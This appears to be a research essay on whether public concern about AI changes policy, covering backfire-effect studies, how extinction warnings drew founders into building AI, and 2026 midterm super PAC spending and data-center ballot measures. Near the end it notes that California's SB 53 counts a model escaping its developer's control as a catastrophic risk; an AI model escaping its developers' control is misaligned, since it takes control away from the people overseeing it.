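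Larger studies have mostly failed to find this backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. The corrections generally moved people towards the facts, including people whose politics gave them a reason to resist. Wood and Porter found something like the original result when they repeated the question about Iraq, but it disappeared with simpler wording.

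Several things probably explain why the early finding didn't hold up. The original result came from a subgroup of a fairly small sample, where chance can easily produce a striking pattern. The question about Iraq was complicated, so some people may have agreed with it for reasons unrelated to the correction. Arguing with an article also takes effort that most people filling in a survey don't make.

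Frightening messages have occasionally backfired too. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of children with diseases that vaccines prevent. The pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Perhaps any picture of a sick child makes a parent think of harm, including harm from vaccines. But Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no conditions under which fear appeals consistently backfired, so this result looks like an exception.

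Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with extinction headlines found no backfire and no clear sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the AI Impacts survey, 15% of people lowered their estimate of the risk, but that isn't evidence of backfire, because people often give different numbers when asked for a probability twice. To show backfire, researchers would need to find that more people lowered their estimates than in a control group, either in the whole sample or among people with particular values.

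### Warnings that attract builders

A warning can also persuade someone who then does the opposite of what its author wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

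Part of this is easy to confirm. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met their early investor Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI in December.

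Anthropic followed a similar logic. According to Nolan, its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, and most early employees came from the AI safety community. Coxon told City AM's readers that staff at the company he had just left understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology themselves.

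A person who hears that AI could be catastrophic also learns that it could be immensely powerful. If he thinks someone will build it anyway, he may decide it is safest to build it first himself. Each new company then gives the others another competitor to worry about.

It is much less clear how much the warnings sped up AI. Altman was teasing a critic as well as describing history, and founders have reasons to present their companies as answers to a great danger rather than as ways to become rich or famous. Hassabis wanted to build general AI long before 2010. The advances in neural networks that made today's systems possible came largely from academics who weren't responding to warnings about extinction, and Google was investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed. Without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, different companies might have appeared a little later, run by people who worried less about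 safety.

Few people who watch a video about AI risk will start an AI company, so a campaign aimed at ordinary voters is less likely to draw people into building AI than essays read by programmers and investors were. The risk is greater for the channels that Abramovitch rated highly for having viewers with relevant talent. Some of those viewers may go into AI safety, and many of that field's jobs are at the companies building the technology.

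## Whether public opinion changes AI policy

Public fear of AI helps a campaign for new laws only if lawmakers respond to it. In a 1983 paper, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied several hundred cases between 1935 and 1979 in which Americans' views on a policy clearly shifted. When the policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often if the shift in opinion was large or the issue was salient. Chance alone would produce a match about half the time. Some matches may also have occurred because a president persuaded both the public and Congress to support a law.

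In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with law on 39 policies across the US states. States where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it, yet the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. This could happen if, for example, states adopted a policy only once support reached 65%. Support would then predict adoption very well, but every state with support between 50% and 65% would be going against its majority. Laws matched opinion more often on issues that got more public attention, probably because legislators risk very little by ignoring public opinion on subjects voters don't follow.

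Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's 2014 analysis of 1,779 proposed policy changes is less encouraging for campaigners. After accounting for what affluent people and organized interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens' views had almost no independent effect. Critics reply that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which leaves few cases that could show whose views affect policy. The public seems to have the least influence on issues like AI, which rank low among voters' priorities and attract lobbying from some of the world's richest companies.

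### Telling legislators what voters think

In an experiment published in 2011, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether learning their constituents' opinions changes how legislators vote. In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature met in a special session to decide what to do with a budget surplus, and one proposal was a one-time tax rebate. Butler and Nickerson polled more than 10,000 residents and sent a random half of the 70 state House members the results for their own districts. The members who got the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

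This suggests that legislators sometimes go against public opinion because they don't know what it is. But the evidence comes from a single vote on a subject everybody understands, and New Mexico's legislators are unpaid and have few staff, whereas a US senator can hire a pollster.

Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter had much less success when they invited 2,346 US legislators to look up their constituents' views on an online dashboard. Only 11% did, and those who looked were no better at estimating what their constituents thought. Butler and Nickerson's letters concerned an upcoming vote, which may be why legislators paid attention to them. An AI campaign might therefore influence legislators more by sending them a district poll in the week of a vote than by getting another million views.

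### What local officials thought of AI

Officials also have views of their own. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials from counties, towns and cities before and after ChatGPT came out, 524 in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later.

| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
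| Same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Pew's surveys showed that the general public became more worried over the same year. Officials may have been responding to voters, but they also read the same news and could try the same chatbot, so ChatGPT may have changed both groups' minds separately. Anyone who claims that public opinion drove an AI law has to account for this possibility.

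Most of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). More than half said they knew too little to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to in the next few years. Many probably hadn't considered that AI companies would soon want to build data centers in their counties.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from its own version.

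Public opinion was on the winning side. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigned against the ban, found roughly three opponents for every supporter. But probably few voters were following one clause of an enormous budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill in the House, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause.

Organized opposition explains more. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, many because they didn't want Washington to overrule their states. The Senate version also put some of the states' federal broadband money at risk. Children's safety groups feared losing state laws on social media. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She negotiated a weaker, five-year version with the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, but then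 withdrew her support.

Once she had done that, the ban was going to fail, and its remaining supporters had no reason to publicly support an unpopular position. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The 99 to 1 result therefore greatly exaggerates how united the senators were, though their reluctance to vote for the ban in public suggests they thought voters might hold it against them.

The vote didn't settle the matter either. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. In August 2026 he was still pressing for a federal framework to override "cumbersome" state laws, Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. The White House also pressured Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia openly criticized the industry's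 political money and won his race for the state Senate.

### Two California bills

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a different one, SB 53, a year later. Polls by SB 1047's supporters had found large majorities for it, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which used a less favorable description of the bill, found more people against it than for it. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill before being polled, so Newsom could reasonably doubt that a veto would lose him votes.

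A change in public opinion can't easily explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, because Americans' general concern about AI hardly moved between 2024 and 2025. The legislation changed much more. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for certain catastrophes and required them to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

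### One Manhattan primary

Two networks of super PACs did most of the spending on AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which wants one set of federal rules to override state laws, is funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and OpenAI's president and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets most of its money from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

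Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who was running for the Democratic nomination in Manhattan's 12th district. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and made regulating AI a key part of his campaign. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. According to Citation Needed, whose Tech Influence Watch project tracks this spending, that was nearly all the network had spent against any candidate by July.

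NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Public First spent roughly $13 million supporting Bores. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives a higher total because she also counts allied groups.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who led him by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, so the result was hardly a victory for light regulation. On election night he told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you".

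Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may have had that effect, but Bores had entered the race only weeks before the attacks began, so most voters wouldn't have known who he was. He then benefited from millions of dollars' worth of favorable adverts. Lasher had help too, including $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor. The race was so close that either side's money could have made the difference, though it's also possible that neither did.

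Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. If legislators elsewhere conclude that writing an AI bill will bring $8 million of attack adverts, some won't write one, regardless of what voters in Manhattan thought.

### The totals without crypto

Most reports after the election combined AI money with cryptocurrency money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), published on 13 November, puts the two industries' super PAC spending at $250 million. About $170 million of that came from crypto, leaving about $80 million from AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $79 million across 68 seats, also from White's tracker. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker with a total of $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from groups that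 favor light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more. Leading the Future raised far more than it spent on candidates and had over $20 million left at the end.

Separating the two industries matters even more for the results. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported the morning after the election that the side with crypto or AI backing had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on losers and $28.3 million on winners. But $64 million of the money spent on losers came from crypto companies and went to the Republican who lost Ohio's Senate race. The AI money in White's list, including primary spending on the same candidates, adds up to about $7.6 million on losers and $2.5 million on winners. AI groups therefore did badly in these races too, but the races accounted for only about an eighth of their total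 spending.

In late October Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The rest went mostly to primaries and safe seats. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future had spent just $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October.

Observers told Sledge that the PACs had realized how unpopular AI was. The PACs may also have been copying Fairshake, crypto's main super PAC, which Leading the Future took as its model. White says Fairshake's approach is to "back the winners" by giving fairly small sums to candidates who will win anyway, which earns their goodwill and makes its record look good. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future had a similar record in the primaries. When CNBC counted, 25 of the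 28 candidates it backed had won and one had lost. High win rates like these are very weak evidence that the money persuaded anyone.

### Adverts that leave out AI

In an analysis for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, Koltai found that the super PACs' adverts often don't mention AI. In Utah, Leading the Future funded an advert saying that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, it funded one that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's side likewise backed a Republican in Texas with adverts suited to Trump's supporters, and a Democrat there with adverts suited to his critics.

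Voters who saw such an advert and then rejected the candidate weren't rejecting a message about AI.

One exception was an advert in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. White reports that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group, paid for the advert, but the group's candidate lost.

### Whether voters punished the industry

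Several results support the idea that they did. The table shows how the main groups fared in the general election races Gage lists. It leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Group | What it wants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Its candidates lost all three competitive races it chose; a Democrat it backed in Florida won |
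| Alliance for a Better Future | Similar; backs Republicans | Its Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa lost |
| Public First | Binding safety rules | Its four Democrats won; four of its five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger rules, and to make AI money "politically toxic" | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | To make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry | All six candidates it opposed lost |

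Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where its network spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, by different estimates, supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the day after the election to have lost had records it rated favorable to AI.

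However, Republicans lost nearly everywhere. Democrats took both houses of Congress, gaining more than 40 House seats by Gage's count. They won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

Party explains the results in the table better than AI does. The groups supported or opposed 24 candidates in these races, 18 Republicans and six Democrats. A prediction that every Republican would lose and every Democrat would win would have been right for 22 of them. The exceptions were Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska who won with Public First's support, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles who lost after Guardrails Alliance opposed him. A Democratic wave can't explain Gomez's defeat, but a single race is weak evidence that AI does.

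In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First the Republican. If voters had been punishing the AI industry, the Democrat should have been in trouble, and he won. The perfect records of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are also less impressive than they look, since nine of the ten people they opposed were Republicans. (They both opposed the losing candidate in Ohio.)

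Newsweek's 13 out of 15 has a similar weakness, because Newsweek doesn't report how many of the Republicans who kept their seats also favored AI. If 70% of all House Republicans did, and AI made no difference to who lost, there would still be about a one in eight chance that 13 or more of the 15 losers favored it. South Carolina isn't decisive either, because Kansas was at least as big an upset, and AI money supporting the losing Republican there came to only $81,000.

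A better test would compare Republicans in similar districts and check whether those with money from the AI industry or a record of backing data centers lost more support than those with neither. Nobody seems to have published one.

### Data centers on the ballot

Local ballot measures avoid the problem of party because people vote directly on data centers. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 measures across ten states. These measures are the clearest case of public opinion changing AI-related policy, because voters didn't have to persuade legislators.

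The 41 places weren't typical, since a measure reaches the ballot only where enough people already care about the issue. But opposition was widespread elsewhere too. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their own communities. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that the main reasons for supporting restrictions were electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction.

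It is harder to say whether this anger decided congressional elections. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in how they voted. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took exit polling of this kind at face value. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, in which AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

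The two polls don't necessarily conflict. A voter who is asked about issues one at a time can call five or six of them a major factor and still have voted mainly because of prices. The 56% also includes anyone who wants more data centers. Cygnal's respondents did show some concern about AI. When the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

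Data centers may also have helped create the Democratic wave, as Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues. In Texas, the Democrat who won the Senate race wanted to end a tax break for data centers that could cost the state $3.3 billion, and the winning candidate for governor had called for a moratorium. A local organizer told Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that rural voters connected that money with the closure of their schools. On this account, voters saw data centers as an example of what they already disliked about the economy, which would be consistent with both polls.

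Campaigning against data centers didn't work everywhere. In a Republican primary in Utah, Karianne Lisonbee attacked the congressman Blake Moore for declining to oppose a huge proposed data center, but Moore won. Researchers could compare how much the vote shifted in counties with a proposed data center and similar counties without one, which would give a much better idea of the effect than any exit poll.

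### The groups' own accounts

None of the groups has admitted defeat. Leading the Future said its work was a "multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would be the real test. In July its spokesman had said the aim was to build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). By that standard the safe seats count as successes, because the people who won them will vote on AI bills however easily they won.

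Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports, though most of the Republicans it supported had lost too. Bores said the money spent on his race had at least drawn more attention to AI as an issue. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

How politicians interpret the election may matter more than why people voted as they did. If members of Congress believe that "Data Center Darline" lost because of AI, they will be more careful about taking the industry's money, even if she lost because of prices and the president. The Democratic majority could also change AI policy for reasons unrelated to public opinion on AI. In June, Kovacevich expected a Democratic Congress to work on a bipartisan AI law whatever the super PACs did.

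### Extinction in votes and laws

There is little sign of extinction risk in these elections. Public First's supporters believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but many of its adverts were about other things. Lasher, who had sponsored the same safety law as Bores, promised to protect "our kids, our jobs, our environment". The NBC exit poll combined AI and data centers in a single question, and no published exit poll seems to have included a question about extinction. At a panel Mills reported on, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, said voters felt that the world was moving too fast and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing.

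Warnings could have had an indirect influence. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same panel that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction also made people somewhat more likely to believe in immediate harms. Hearing that AI might kill everyone may make people a little more willing to vote against a data center, but nobody has measured this.

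Concern about catastrophe has influenced laws more than votes. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and it lists a model escaping its developer's control as one of the causes. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

A few legislators, researchers and advocacy groups were mainly responsible for both laws. Broad public support for regulation probably made it safer for legislators to vote for them, and it may have discouraged the governors from vetoing them, but there is little sign that voters demanded them. Both laws stop well short of what the groups most worried about extinction want. No US legislature seems to have passed a ban on developing superintelligence, or even a temporary pause.

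The restrictions on data centers might slow AI development more than either law does, since larger models need more computing power. But the people who voted for the restrictions were mostly concerned about electricity bills and their own towns. A company that can't build in one county can also look for another that wants the tax revenue.
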